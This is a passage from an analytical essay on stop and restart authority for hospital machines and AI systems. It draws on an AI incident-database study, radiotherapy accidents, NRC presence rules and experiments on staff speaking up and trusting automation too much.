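Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, to find out how often harmful AI systems are stopped. He took 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026 and set 80 aside to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then coded the other 1,400 without access to each other's answers. They recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

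Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or 80%. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. In 2016, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall hit a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez counts the incident as having no stop. In the 241 incidents with a stop, an automatic technical cutoff stopped the system in only 32. Companies, agencies, courts and infrastructure providers stopped it in the rest.

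Of the 972 incidents without a stop, 340 involved a stop that someone could have used but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the necessary legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and the necessary technology in 126. For physical harms, missing technology was more common than missing authority, with 51 cases compared with 13.

This is only weak evidence that hospitals should worry more about whether a robot can be stopped than about who may stop it. Only nine of the 51 cases involved robots, and those were in assorted settings, so we can learn little from them about a ward where the stop button works but staff are unsure whether they may press it. Another 18 cases involved chatbots and similar systems, which caused physical harm through conversation, for instance by giving medical advice. The breakdown by type of harm was also exploratory: Perez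 had not registered it as a hypothesis beforehand.

The coding adds uncertainty. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, and on whether a stop was feasible in about 60%. Some agreement is due to chance, which a measure called Cohen's kappa (κ) takes into account:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

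The models agreed on feasibility in 60% of cases. The κ of 0.32 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 41%, so the improvement over chance was modest for such an important judgement. There is no agreement figure for whether the missing element was legal or technical, because Perez recorded that only after resolving the disagreements.

Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez re-examined 24 cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding in five. He had chosen hard cases, so the error rate across all the incidents is probably lower than one in five, but nobody knows by how much. He resolved disagreements about physical harms himself, so the results on physical harms depend partly on the judgement of one person who was also testing his own theory.

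The figure of 506 also depends on Perez's decision to classify harms from deepfakes and similar content on online platforms as lacking legal authority. Perez acknowledges that another reader could call many of these harms technical, but the choice has little bearing on robots. A more serious limitation for hospitals is that the database contains only publicly reported incidents. If a nurse stops a robot and nobody is hurt, the event will probably never appear in it.

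### Anyone present, one named person, or a specialist

A hospital could give stop authority to anyone present, to one named person for each machine, or only to a specialist. The best choice depends largely on what a needless stop costs. Let *H* be the harm that a stop prevents if the danger is real, and *C* the harm that it causes if the danger is not. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, stopping is better than continuing when

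p > C / (C + H)

If a delivery robot might knock someone over, the fall could be 99 times as harmful as a needless stop. Stopping the robot is then worthwhile whenever the chance of real danger exceeds 1%, so even people who are usually wrong should be free to press the button. For a pump that maintains blood pressure, a needless interruption might be half as harmful as the fault it is meant to end. Stopping the pump would then be worthwhile only if the chance of real danger exceeded about 33%, which a visitor could hardly judge. These numbers are illustrative, but one rule for all machines would be a mistake because the relative harm of a needless stop varies between them.

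Letting anyone stop a machine gives the power to whoever is closest. According to Perez, the Metropolitan Railway in London did this in 1898 by requiring drivers, guards and gatekeepers to carry small explosive charges that they could place on the rails to stop a train. But people may misuse the power or fail to use it. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. On a ward, a confused patient or a curious child might press the button. When everyone has the power, each person may leave it to someone else, as riders did when a man was trapped on an escalator near Boston in 2026.

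Giving this authority to one named person makes it clear who has to act. That person can be called the on-site steward, though this is not an established job title. The steward is physically present, holds stop authority over the machine and answers for its handover to a qualified person. She can learn where the brake release is and practise lowering a patient by hand. But she takes breaks, and a colleague who sees the danger first may wait for her. The role may also be unfair to her. A steward responsible for four robots on two floors would be what legal scholars call a "liability sponge", a person who absorbs the blame for a machine without really controlling it.

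Letting only specialists stop a device reduces needless stops where stopping is dangerous, but specialists can misread a situation. In 2014, control room staff at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar condensation problem. The real cause was a toxic chemical, which killed four workers. Specialists may also be too far away. The person who notices that a patient is turning blue is usually at the bedside, while the specialist may be in the clinical engineering department.

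California's oil refineries combine two of these arrangements. After a 2012 fire at a Chevron refinery, the state required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a process hazard, and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. This suits a life-sustaining pump or ventilator, where anyone may raise the alarm and a clinician who can take over the treatment decides whether to stop the machine. It would be too slow for a moving robot. Anyone should be able to halt the robot's movement, provided the designer has made that halt safe, and the steward should then take charge of the patient and the machine.

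Other staff should therefore keep their power to stop a device when a hospital gives that power to stewards. A hospital that introduced stewards and told other staff not to press the stop button could become less safe, because the person closest to the device would no longer be allowed to act. Perez's study does not compare these arrangements, so the case for combining them rests on reasoning about delay and needless stops.

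### Who may restart the machine

Restarting a robot deserves a separate rule from stopping it. A person may have only a second to decide whether to stop a robot, and seeing a danger is reason enough. Restarting it brings back any remaining danger, so whoever does it needs to know why the robot stopped, and usually has time to investigate. A visitor who rightly stopped a transfer robot, for example, would not know whether its brakes still work.

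Eide and Holt similarly propose in *ARC-2* that a confirmed deviation should automatically narrow what a robot may do, but that widening its permissions again should require human review. They reason that an unnecessary restriction is recoverable, whereas the harm from too much freedom may not be. This is convincing for a delivery robot but fails for a ventilator, because every minute without treatment matters. Restoring treatment has to be as fast as stopping the faulty machine, and normally requires a spare device.

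Someone also needs to be in charge between stop and restart. Perez describes how firefighters put out a locomotive fire on an oil train parked above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013. They followed railway instructions and shut down the engine, which had been supplying the air brakes. The pressure leaked away, the handbrakes were too weak to hold the train, and it rolled into the town and killed 47 people. A halted lift robot could also become dangerous if a well-meaning person switched off something it relied on. The steward should stay with the machine or keep it clearly labelled until someone qualified takes over.

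Recovery in *ARC-2* starts with shadow mode, in which a person confirms each consequential action, followed by a supervised trial and an audit. The robot regains its authorisation only after the audit has found the root cause and confirmed the repair. If its authorisation was revoked completely, it must also pass its full certification again as a fourth step.

Eide and Holt also want any confirmed failure that led to recertification to become a compulsory test. A robot that misjudged a patient's weight would have to pass a test with a similar patient, not just do well on a new set of tasks. This is one of the most useful parts of the proposal, since a good average score could otherwise hide the original fault.

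The order of the steps is questionable for a transfer robot. If a hospital followed them literally after a patient fell, the robot could be lifting people in a supervised trial before anyone had found the cause. Confirming each movement offers limited protection if the brake is slipping. It would be better to find the fault first and run the early trials with a weighted dummy.

Aviation regulators have sometimes let aircraft return to service before a failure was fully explained. American regulators grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents in January 2013. They let it fly again once operators had modified the battery system by an approved method, although the accident investigation had not finished. The test was whether the fix had removed the risk. A hospital could apply the same test to a robot if, for instance, a new mechanical guard made it impossible for the injury to happen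 again, whatever the software did. If the only fix is a software update, the hospital has much more reason to insist on knowing the cause.

A narrow restart power can discourage people from stopping the machine. If a nurse knows that pressing the button will put the ward's only lift robot out of service until Monday, the loss from a needless stop, *C*, rises, and she will want to be surer of the danger before she presses it. Eide and Holt see the same problem with suspensions that never end, which would give operators a reason to avoid detection.

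The restart rule should therefore depend on the reason for the stop. If a visitor pressed the button by mistake, the steward should be able to inspect the robot and restart it within minutes, at any hour. If the robot touched someone without hurting them, she should need a clinical engineer's agreement to restart it. After an injury or an unexplained movement, the robot should stay out of use until people whose schedules do not depend on it have reviewed the evidence. The reviewers should hear from the person who pressed the button, who may be the only one who saw what the robot did.

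## The case for a person on site

A hospital that appoints a steward may wonder why she has to be in the building. One remote supervisor in an operations centre can look after many machines. The argument for having someone on site has five premises:

1. People can notice some dangers only from inside the room.
2. Some harm grows faster than a remote supervisor can get help to the patient.
3. Automatic stops miss hazards that nobody specified.
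4. A halted machine may need a pair of hands to make the patient safe.
5. A person who has to ask permission will act late.

Where all five premises hold, the hospital needs someone close to the machine who may act without asking permission. They don't all hold for a delivery robot that stops in an empty corridor, for example, because nobody needs to intervene physically. The premise about permission supports only giving someone authority, which a remote supervisor could also have.

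### What people notice at the bedside

A remote supervisor has the camera picture and whatever readings the machine sends. A nurse beside the patient can also smell burning, hear a change in breathing or feel that an arm has gone stiff.

Nielsen, Langensiepen and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system*, held focus groups with 16 nurses in Germany about a robot under development that would reposition and hold bedridden patients. The nurses raised safety themselves, although the prepared questions did not cover it. One feared that the robot could break a patient's bones if it met muscular resistance. A nurse who turns a patient by hand feels that resistance and eases off. A nurse standing next to the robot could at least keep a hand on the limb and see the patient wince, while one in another building would depend on the robot's force sensor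 and the camera angle. The nurses had not worked with the robot, so their remarks are informed guesses about what might go wrong.

The word "only" makes the premise too strong. An engineer can add a sensor for almost any danger she has thought of, and a force sensor may measure resistance better than a hand. But a person in the room can notice things nobody chose a sensor for.

The person on site has to be watching, though, and people are poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails. One nurse expected colleagues to rely too much on the technology. A patient's relative thought nurses might communicate more with the robot than with the patient.

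Infusion pumps raise the same worry. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* examined autonomous infusion in intensive care. It covered the whole clinical system, including staff and their procedures, in four scenarios with different degrees of automation. The researchers asked the people concerned about risk, handover and the investigation of accidents, then applied three methods of safety analysis. One traces how ordinary variations in people's work can combine into an accident, and another checks each step of a task for likely human errors.

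The resulting concerns included automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, and the handover of control from pump to nurse. According to the University of York, an autonomous pump has to recognise the limits of its performance and predict how the clinical situation will develop. A nurse who takes over only after the pump has reached its limits has little time to work out what it was doing. The project made six recommendations to developers, healthcare providers and regulators. Its methods can show how a bedside nurse might fail, but not how often that would happen or whether a remote supervisor would do better.

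The fact that people are poor at monitoring is a strong objection to paying someone to watch a machine all day. It is a weaker objection to relying on a nurse who has other reasons to look at the patient every few minutes. It also applies to remote supervisors, who may have a dozen screens to watch and are not at the bedside.

### What a delay costs with an infusion pump

Suppose a pump meant to give 5 mL of a drug per hour runs at 50 mL per hour. If *t* is the time in hours until someone stops it, the excess volume in millilitres is

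excess = (50 − 5) × t

The difference of 45 mL per hour is 0.75 mL per minute. If a nurse at the bedside stops the pump after 20 seconds, the excess is 0.25 mL, as much as the patient should have received in three minutes. If the pump runs for five minutes, the excess is 3.75 mL, or 45 minutes' worth.

A response through a remote supervisor could plausibly take five minutes. The supervisor might take a minute to open the alarm, another to check the camera and the patient's record, and a third to reach a nurse on the ward by phone. The nurse might then need two minutes to leave her own patient and walk over.

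A remote supervisor who could stop the pump directly might do so within a minute, limiting the excess to 0.75 mL. But if life-sustaining pumps reject stop commands from the network to protect against attackers, the hospital depends on someone near the bed to stop the pump.

These times all start at the moment when somebody, or some alarm, detects the problem. The table adds the time that passes before then.

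| Time before anyone notices | Excess if a nurse then takes 20 seconds | Excess if a remote chain then takes 5 minutes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 mL | 3.75 mL | 15 |
| 2 minutes | 1.75 mL | 5.25 mL | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 22.75 mL | 26.25 mL | 1.15 |

The person on site has a large advantage only if she, or an alarm, detects the fault early. If nobody on site notices for half an hour, a remote supervisor who watches the flow rate and calls after two minutes would protect the patient far better. Being on site also doesn't guarantee a 20-second response. A steward helping someone at the other end of the ward may take as long as the remote chain.

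Sensors react faster than people. A pump that checked its own flow against a limit of 20 mL per hour could stop within a second, after delivering about 0.01 mL too much. Hospitals should want such limits. But if a nurse typed 50 instead of 5 and nobody had set a limit for that drug, the pump would run as programmed and detect no fault. A colleague who knew the prescription could see at a glance that the rate was wrong.

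### The 1992 death in Indiana, Pennsylvania

A 1992 radiotherapy accident is the clearest case of an automatic system missing a hazard that its users had not considered. It also suggests that having people nearby is not enough to ensure safety.

The treatment was high-dose-rate brachytherapy. A machine called a remote afterloader pushes a small, intensely radioactive source, fixed to the tip of a thin cable, through a catheter to the tumour. The machine leaves the source there for a planned time and then pulls it back into a shielded container.

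On 16 November 1992, an 82-year-old woman received this treatment at the Indiana Regional Cancer Center in Indiana, Pennsylvania, from an Omnitron 2000 machine with an iridium-192 source. She had five catheters, and staff had trouble getting the source into the fifth. At some point the cable broke, leaving the source in one of the other four. Staff removed the fifth catheter and sent her back to her nursing home with the other four catheters and the source still in place.

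She died on 21 November. The autopsy report gave the cause of death as "Acute Radiational Exposure And Consequences Thereof". The cancer center did not yet know that it had lost a source. Alarms at a waste incinerator in Warren, Ohio, eventually detected the source, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) investigation report, *Loss of an Iridium-192 Source and Therapy Misadministration* (NUREG-1480, 1993). The center told the NRC on 1 December, 15 days after the treatment. By then the source had exposed more than 90 other people. The NRC's *Release of Patients After Brachytherapy Treatment with Remote Afterloading Devices* (1993) puts the highest of their doses at 22 rem, about 18 times what a radiation worker could lawfully receive in three months.

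Staff were on site, and they had a warning. A radiation monitor on the treatment room wall sounded at times when the source should have been back in its container. They also had a Geiger counter that would have found the source. The NRC (1992) gave three reasons in its preliminary findings why they missed it:

- They did not consider a broken cable a credible accident.
- Some of them distrusted the wall monitor because it had sounded before when there was no radiation.
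- They trusted the machine's control computer, which they said showed the source fully retracted.

The NRC's *Release of Patients Treated with Temporary Implants* (1992) reported that repeated false alarms appeared to have conditioned staff to ignore the monitor.

The premise that automatic stops miss unspecified hazards therefore holds. People can notice such hazards, but they may not believe what they notice. The staff had not thought of a broken cable either, so they explained the alarm away.

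### The same failure in Pittsburgh

Three weeks later, on 7 December, the cable of another Omnitron 2000 broke at a Pittsburgh center run by the same company. The machine signalled that the source had not fully retracted. The medical physicist went in with a Geiger counter, which confirmed the alarm, and saw the source in the catheter, between the patient and the machine. He cut the catheter on the patient's side of the source and got her out of the room. He then went back and put the source into a shielded container with forceps. The NRC estimated her extra dose at 0.5 to 1.0 rem, comparable to the dose from many routine diagnostic procedures. The NRC (1992) concluded that the staff's fast action had apparently prevented an injury.

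The two cases differed in more than the human response, because the physicist in Pittsburgh had several advantages. His machine indicated a problem, whereas the one in Indiana seemed to indicate success. The source was outside the patient, where he could see it. Investigators had also been in the area for four days, looking into a death at a sister center, so he probably no longer thought a broken cable impossible. The comparison still shows what a trained person with the right instrument can do within minutes. A supervisor on a video link could have diagnosed the fault but could not have cut the catheter.

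Medtech Insight later reported that Omnitron would add an internal monitor to detect the source itself and verify that it had returned. Once someone has identified a hazard, a sensor is often the best protection against it. People on site matter most before the hazard is identified, and at least one death involving this machine occurred during that period.

### What the presence rule requires

In April 1993 the NRC asked hospitals with high-dose-rate afterloaders to keep the responsible physician and either the medical physicist or the radiation safety officer physically present during every treatment. It defined presence as "within audible range of normal human speech".

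The current rule, 10 CFR 35.615 (eCFR), varies the requirement by machine. In the table, "authorised physician" means a physician approved to use the radioactive material, whom the rule calls an "authorised user".

| Machine | At the start of treatment | During the rest of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| High-dose-rate afterloader | Authorised physician and medical physicist present | Physicist present, with the authorised physician or a trained physician under that person's supervision |
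| Medium-dose-rate or pulsed-dose-rate afterloader | Physicist present, with the authorised physician or a trained, supervised physician | Physicist immediately available, with the authorised physician or a supervised person trained to remove the applicators |
| Gamma radiosurgery machine | Authorised physician and physicist present | Both present throughout |

None of these people has to stand beside the patient, where the radiation would reach them. Except with low-dose machines, the hospital has to provide viewing and intercom systems so that staff can observe the patient continuously from the console, and the machine must shield the source when the door opens. The rule thus combines remote observation with trained people a few steps away, and hospitals could do the same for other machines.

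A physicist at the console might not have saved the patient in Indiana, since the physicist could have distrusted the wall monitor too. Other requirements in the same regulations address that failure more directly. Anyone who enters the treatment room must check with a radiation monitor that levels have returned to normal. Before releasing a patient treated with an afterloader, staff must check the patient and the machine with a portable detector. Operators, physicists and authorised physicians must practise the emergency procedures when they start and at least once a year.

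In 1992, the rules already required staff to check for radiation with a portable monitor after treatment. Following the rules would have prevented the accident, and several members of the NRC's medical advisory committee gave this as a reason for the agency not to overreact. However, staff who believe the source is safely back have little reason to perform a check that seems pointless, which is why the annual drill matters. Some committee members also objected to audible room alarms because they thought the alarms would frighten patients.

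These regulations may soon change. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its medical rules in *Reducing Barriers to Medical Use Licensing*, following a presidential order to overhaul the agency's regulations. Its list of main provisions includes "performance-based safety criteria" for modern gamma radiosurgery machines but does not mention the presence requirement for high-dose-rate afterloaders.

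### False alarms and needless stops

The false alarms in Indiana support another objection, that a person with the power to stop a machine will sometimes stop it needlessly and interrupt care. Staff who have seen many false alarms have a sensible reason to carry on when the next one sounds, because if only one alarm in 200 is genuine, a person who ignores them all is right 199 times out of 200.

Besides stopping or carrying on, the staff in Indiana could have checked with the Geiger counter. If each check takes one minute, checking after all 200 alarms would take a little over three hours and would find the one lost source. The treatment was already over, so the check would not have interrupted anything.

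With many machines, a person on site can check before acting. A nurse who doubts a pump's reading can look at the patient, feel the pulse and read the label on the syringe before deciding what to do. There may be no time for this with a moving robot. A steward's rule could therefore be to stop a moving machine before checking it, but to check first if the machine is sustaining the patient and the check takes only seconds.

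### Hands and permission

When a radiation source goes inside the body, the radiation rules allow a hospital to perform only treatments in which staff can quickly remove a jammed or detached source. The hospital must also keep the emergency equipment near the room. A hospital could set a similar condition for a lift robot and begin a transfer only when someone who can lower the patient by hand is there.

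Surgical robots that work inside the body need a person on site even more. İnam, Kahvecioğlu and Okay (2026), in *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot*, asked ten clinicians and engineers about a tiny robot, so far only a design, that would travel through the uterus and remove polyps. The robot would navigate on its own, but a physician would approve every irreversible step and could pause, redirect, abort or retrieve it over a wireless link. The experts considered physician supervision essential. A wireless command could stop the robot from anywhere, but if the robot lost power inside the uterus, someone in the room would have to remove it. The design allows for this by letting the physician switch to conventional surgery.

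The strongest reason to have someone on site is that some interventions need hands, which better cameras and faster networks cannot replace. This reason applies only to machines that hold, enter or sustain a patient. The person also has to be trained. If the Pittsburgh physicist had cut the catheter on the wrong side of the source, he would have left the source attached to the patient.

The premise that waiting for permission causes harm rests mostly on arithmetic. If the nurse beside the runaway pump has to spend two minutes phoning a doctor before she may stop it, the patient receives another 1.5 mL. The brachytherapy accidents add little support. Nothing in the NRC's findings suggests that the staff in Indiana were waiting for permission to pick up the Geiger counter; they did not think they needed the counter. Giving staff authority removes one cause of delay, but it doesn't make them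 suspicious at the right moment, and experiments on speaking up and overtrust suggest that this is a separate problem.

### Blame without control

A steward can also end up with liability that should fall on the hospital or the vendor, because both can point out that she was there and had a stop button.

Whether it is fair to hold a steward responsible for a robot's lift depends on what she could have done. If she is responsible for four lift robots, and each is lifting someone 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least two will be lifting at once about 5% of the time. If each is in use 30% of the time, that figure rises to about 35%. For more than a third of her shift, she would be responsible for a lift she could not attend. A hospital can calculate this before it assigns the machines.

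The steward also needs the power to refuse to start the robot. One of the nurses who spoke to Nielsen and colleagues expected pressure from employers to use an expensive robot simply because they had paid for it. Others feared that managers would use the robot's recordings to monitor their work and hold them accountable. If the steward can press the stop button but cannot refuse to use the robot when the night shift is two people short, she can intervene only in the last few seconds of a problem that began hours earlier.

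The radiation rules offer a better model. They require the "licensee", normally the hospital or clinic, to provide the physician, physicist, training, drills and equipment. If the physicist is absent, the licensee has broken the rule. A policy on stewards could likewise make the hospital responsible for having a trained and unhurried person at the machine, and hold the steward responsible only for what she did with the time and information she had.

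### The cost in staff time

If someone has to attend a machine constantly, it may save no labour. This objection is decisive for delivery robots, because an employee who walked beside Turbo Teddy on each run would be doing the runner's old job.

Constant attendance on an infusion pump that runs day and night would take 24 hours of staff time a day. If a nurse attended only six changes of syringe or rate, at five minutes each, she would spend half an hour. Constant attendance adds much less work in an operating room, where the surgical team is present anyway. If a patient transfer normally takes two nurses and a lift robot allows one to do it safely, the hospital saves half the labour even though that nurse stays with the patient throughout.

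The nurses in the German focus groups feared that their robot would add to their workload. A hospital that counts the hours a robot saves should therefore subtract the hours staff spend watching, rescuing and restarting it.

### Constant presence, risky steps or remote supervision

Hospitals have three realistic arrangements to choose from.

| Arrangement | Who can act, and how soon | Main weakness | Machines it could suit |
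|---|---|---|---|
| Constant presence | A trained person, within seconds | High staff cost, and attention drifts | Surgical robots, radiosurgery machines, lift robots while they hold a patient |
| Presence for risky steps | A trained person, within seconds during those steps and within minutes otherwise | The hospital may choose the wrong steps | Infusion pumps, ventilators |
| Remote supervision with local stop buttons | Anyone nearby can halt the machine, but trained help may take minutes | There may be nobody nearby | Delivery robots, robots that move empty beds |

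The risky steps can be hard to identify. For pulsed-dose-rate afterloaders, the NRC requires staff to be present at the start of treatment and immediately available afterwards. Yet the cable in Pittsburgh broke at the end, as the machine was withdrawing the source. For an infusion pump, the obvious steps are the first connection, each change of syringe and each change of rate. A hospital should also include the points when a closed-loop pump takes over dosing and when control returns to staff. Between these steps, the pump still needs limits, alarms and someone close enough to respond.

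Remote supervision of machines that act on patients has little track record so far. Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo reviewed 93 systems for remote care in *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (2027), which has been accepted for next year's volume of its journal. Only four systems had reached sustained use, and all four only analyse, alert or recommend, leaving any action to people. Another 22 can propose, trigger or carry out an action, but only seven of these have reached a pilot and none has gone further. Most of this work concerns care at home, and the search excluded surgical robots, so the review offers little evidence about vendors' operations centres for hospital fleets. Ragusa and colleagues think systems that leave the action to people may be easier to bring into use. If so, the missing track record reflects the difficulty of governing remote action and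 does not prove it unsafe.

Remote supervision also tends to rely on people on site without counting them as part of the arrangement. For example, the vendor's supervisor sees that a delivery robot has pinned a drip stand against a wall and phones the ward. Whoever answers becomes the steward, and may not know where the brake release is. A hospital that chooses this arrangement should give the supervisor the number of a trained person on every shift and agree on how quickly that person must arrive. It can test the agreement by raising a mock alarm at three in the morning and timing how long the trained person takes to reach the robot.

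## Whether staff use the power to stop

A steward who reaches a machine in time may still not stop it. Four steps lead to a useful stop, and each can fail separately. Suppose a lift robot's sling is pressing on a patient's throat:

1. Noticing. A nurse sees where the sling is, or hears the patient's breathing change.
2. Judging. She concludes that the patient is in danger and that the robot is not just adjusting its grip.
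3. Daring. She is willing to interrupt, although the senior nurse in charge has told her to carry on.
4. Acting. She finds the right button, presses it and gets the patient down.

The probability of a useful stop is the product of the four probabilities, each taken on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded:

P = n × j × d × a

If every step succeeds 90% of the time, staff stop the device about 66% of the time. If they dare to act only 64% of the time and the other steps stay at 90%, the figure falls to 47%. Making staff more willing to act does not help when they have not noticed the danger.

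Most of the research measures whether people challenge a colleague, not whether they stop a machine. A robot has no rank, so staff may find it easier to interrupt than a surgeon. But a senior colleague has usually decided to use the robot, so stopping it can feel like overruling that person.

### Trusting the machine too much

People who trust a machine too much may fail at the first two steps. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette and colleagues, 2016) reports the classic robot experiment. A robot guided volunteers to a meeting room, then the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit instead of the door the volunteers had come in by. All 26 followed it, although half had just watched it lose its way. They may have assumed that nobody would endanger them in an experiment, so the result probably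 overstates how readily people would follow a robot in a real fire.

Clinicians show a similar tendency when they read images. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced readers dropped from 82% to about 46%, so experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

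The participants in that experiment were reading mammograms and had no moving machine to stop. But a nurse who believes a pump's display over the patient's colour makes the same mistake, as did the staff in Indiana who believed the control computer over the alarm on the wall.

### Challenging a doctor who is making a mistake

Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021), in *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, isolated the third step unusually well. They told 59 Canadian students, 40 in respiratory therapy and 19 training as paramedics, that the study was about personality. Each student then helped an actor playing a senior doctor, who repeatedly failed to insert a breathing tube into a manikin as its simulated oxygen level fell. The doctor dismissed questions and suggestions. Only a direct challenge, such as telling him to stop or starting to ventilate the manikin,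 counted as speaking up.

All the students realised that the patient was in danger, but only 38 (64%) challenged the doctor directly. The other 21 read the oxygen level aloud five times on average, compared with three times among those who challenged him. They seem to have hoped that he would draw the conclusion himself.

The actor usually said that he was ultimately responsible for what happened. All 21 students who never challenged him heard this, and some backed away from the bed. But 28 others challenged him after hearing it, and one answered that everyone was responsible for the patient. The remaining ten challenged him before he could finish the sentence. The experiment had no comparison group that never heard the sentence, so it can't show how much difference the sentence made.

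In half the sessions, another actor played the patient's distraught sister. Among respiratory therapy students, 17 of 20 challenged the doctor when the sister was present, compared with six of 20 when she was absent. Violato and colleagues had expected the distraction to make students more obedient. Among paramedic students, the difference was not significant. The sister may have made the danger harder to ignore, or given the students someone to speak up for. If so, a worried relative at the bedside could make staff more likely to stop a robot, and hospitals should be cautious about sending relatives out during a robot's first transfers.

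The senior person's manner may matter even more. In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), 55 medical students learned on a simulator to burn tissue before cutting it. They then assisted at a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube, where the surgeon told them to cut without burning. He had told one randomly chosen group things like "Your opinion is important," and had told the other to do as he said and save their questions. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82%) questioned the order and did not cut, compared with eight of 27 (30%) in the discouraged group.

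Qualified staff are indirect too, even though an experienced nurse has less to fear from a senior doctor than a student does. *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm* describes 13 obstetric simulations in which an obstetrician made deliberate errors. The 39 participants included nurses, midwives and doctors, and those with less authority mostly hinted at the problem. A hint can work if the person in charge is listening, but it does not work on a robot, which is one reason to give staff a physical button.

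*Maybe I'm not that approachable*, based on the same simulations, argues that researchers have focused on making junior staff braver and neglected how team leaders keep them quiet. The surgeon experiment supports this, since a few sentences from the leader created a gap of about 50 percentage points between two otherwise similar groups of students in the share who spoke up.

### Whether training makes people speak up

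In Violato and colleagues' experiment, more than a third of the students did not challenge the doctor in a simulation, even though they had practised speaking up for patient safety about three weeks earlier. A week before the simulation, about half of the students had also written about how obedience could harm a patient and what they would do to prevent it. Violato and colleagues hoped the writing would make these students see themselves as people who speak up, but it made no detectable difference.

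Raemer and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists from five Boston institutions to a 50-minute workshop either before or after a simulated operation. The simulation gave each of them three occasions to challenge a colleague, one each with a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist. The workshop made no statistically significant difference on any of them, but with about 35 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a large effect, of roughly 30 percentage points if half the untrained anaesthetists spoke up.

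The hurdles the anaesthetists mentioned most often were uncertainty about the problem, stereotypes about others on the team, familiarity with the person, respect for experience and the repercussions they expected. Uncertainty affects the judging step, and an assertiveness course will not teach an anaesthetist to recognise whether a robot arm is behaving normally. They also said that having a second opinion helped, so a steward could be useful as someone to ask, provided the machine is already at rest or the question takes only a second.

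Other results are mixed. According to *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, an earlier workshop by Pian-Smith and colleagues improved how anaesthetists spoke up, although the participants knew they would get to practise speaking up. In *Development and Evaluation of a “Speak-Up” Program for Patient Safety*, nursing students trained in virtual reality. Between 7% and 86% of them stayed silent, depending on the scenario, and silence was no more common in the hardest scenarios than in the easiest. The students did the easy ones first, so practice may have offset the difficulty.

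Another approach is to hold briefings during the operation, which involve the surgeon as well as the rest of the team. In the before-and-after study *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up*, scrub technicians, anaesthesia staff and circulating nurses said speaking up was easier after surgical teams introduced structured briefings. However, these were the participants' own ratings, which were already about 6 on a seven-point scale before the briefings began, and nobody tested what they would do when the surgeon made a mistake. Anaesthesia staff and circulating nurses found speaking up harder during difficult operations, when a stop is perhaps most likely to be necessary.

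Speaking up may also be associated with better care in general. ECRI's *Speak-Up Techniques Result in Improved Outcomes in Simulated Anesthesia Induction* (2012) describes 31 teams, each with a nurse and a trainee anaesthetist, that faced eight unexpected events in a simulation. Teams that spoke up more performed better technically, but the study was observational, and more skilled people may be more willing to speak up.

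### Virginia Mason's patient safety alerts

Virginia Mason, the Seattle hospital that borrowed Toyota's idea of stopping the line, has the best-known programme for getting all staff to use this power. Any employee who sees that a patient has been harmed, or could be, can send a patient safety alert by phone or online. *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* explains that staff are required, not just allowed, to report, and must do whatever is necessary to stop the harm at once.

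The hospital's managers worried about the consequences of this rule. One feared that they would never get the line started again, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*. Kaplan, who led the hospital, insisted on the programme anyway and asked his executives to drop what they were doing and respond to alerts in person. An executive who comes to the bedside shows staff that the hospital takes the alert seriously. The executive also has authority over doctors, which a nurse's immediate supervisor may not have.

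Staff used the programme often. Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases* reports that the hospital received its 50,000th alert in September 2014 and was averaging 879 a month by the end of that year. Its target was 1,000 a month, so it evidently did not treat each alert as a failure.

These figures show that staff will report problems in large numbers when reporting is easy and expected. They do not measure how often staff stopped anything, because an alert can also concern harm that has already happened. In 2004 a radiology patient died after being injected with chlorhexidine, a cleaning fluid, instead of contrast solution. *Washington health system scores high in safety and quality* recounts that the alert followed the event and that the investigation traced the error to unlabelled syringes. The courage to stop the injection could not have helped,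 because staff could not tell from an unlabelled syringe that it held the wrong fluid. The hospital fixed the problem by changing its system, and then shared the change with others.

Another case involved a doctor's handwritten prescription. When he showed it to a room full of colleagues, about half read the dose as 25 milligrams and the rest as 75. According to Virginia Mason Institute's *A Doctor's Courage*, the investigation found that the ward clerk, the pharmacist and the nurse should each have used their power to stop the line, but none did. Each may have found the order clear enough, or assumed that the next person would check.

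The number of alerts, like the number of incident reports on surgical robots, cannot show whether patients became safer, because a rise may only mean that staff became more willing to report. Virginia Mason was also applying Toyota's methods to much of its other work, so even a real fall in injuries would have several possible causes. Better evidence would be the share of alerts that staff sent before a patient was harmed, together with a comparison of injury rates at Virginia Mason and similar hospitals without the programme, based on an independent review of patient records.

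### What nurses say about robots and stopping

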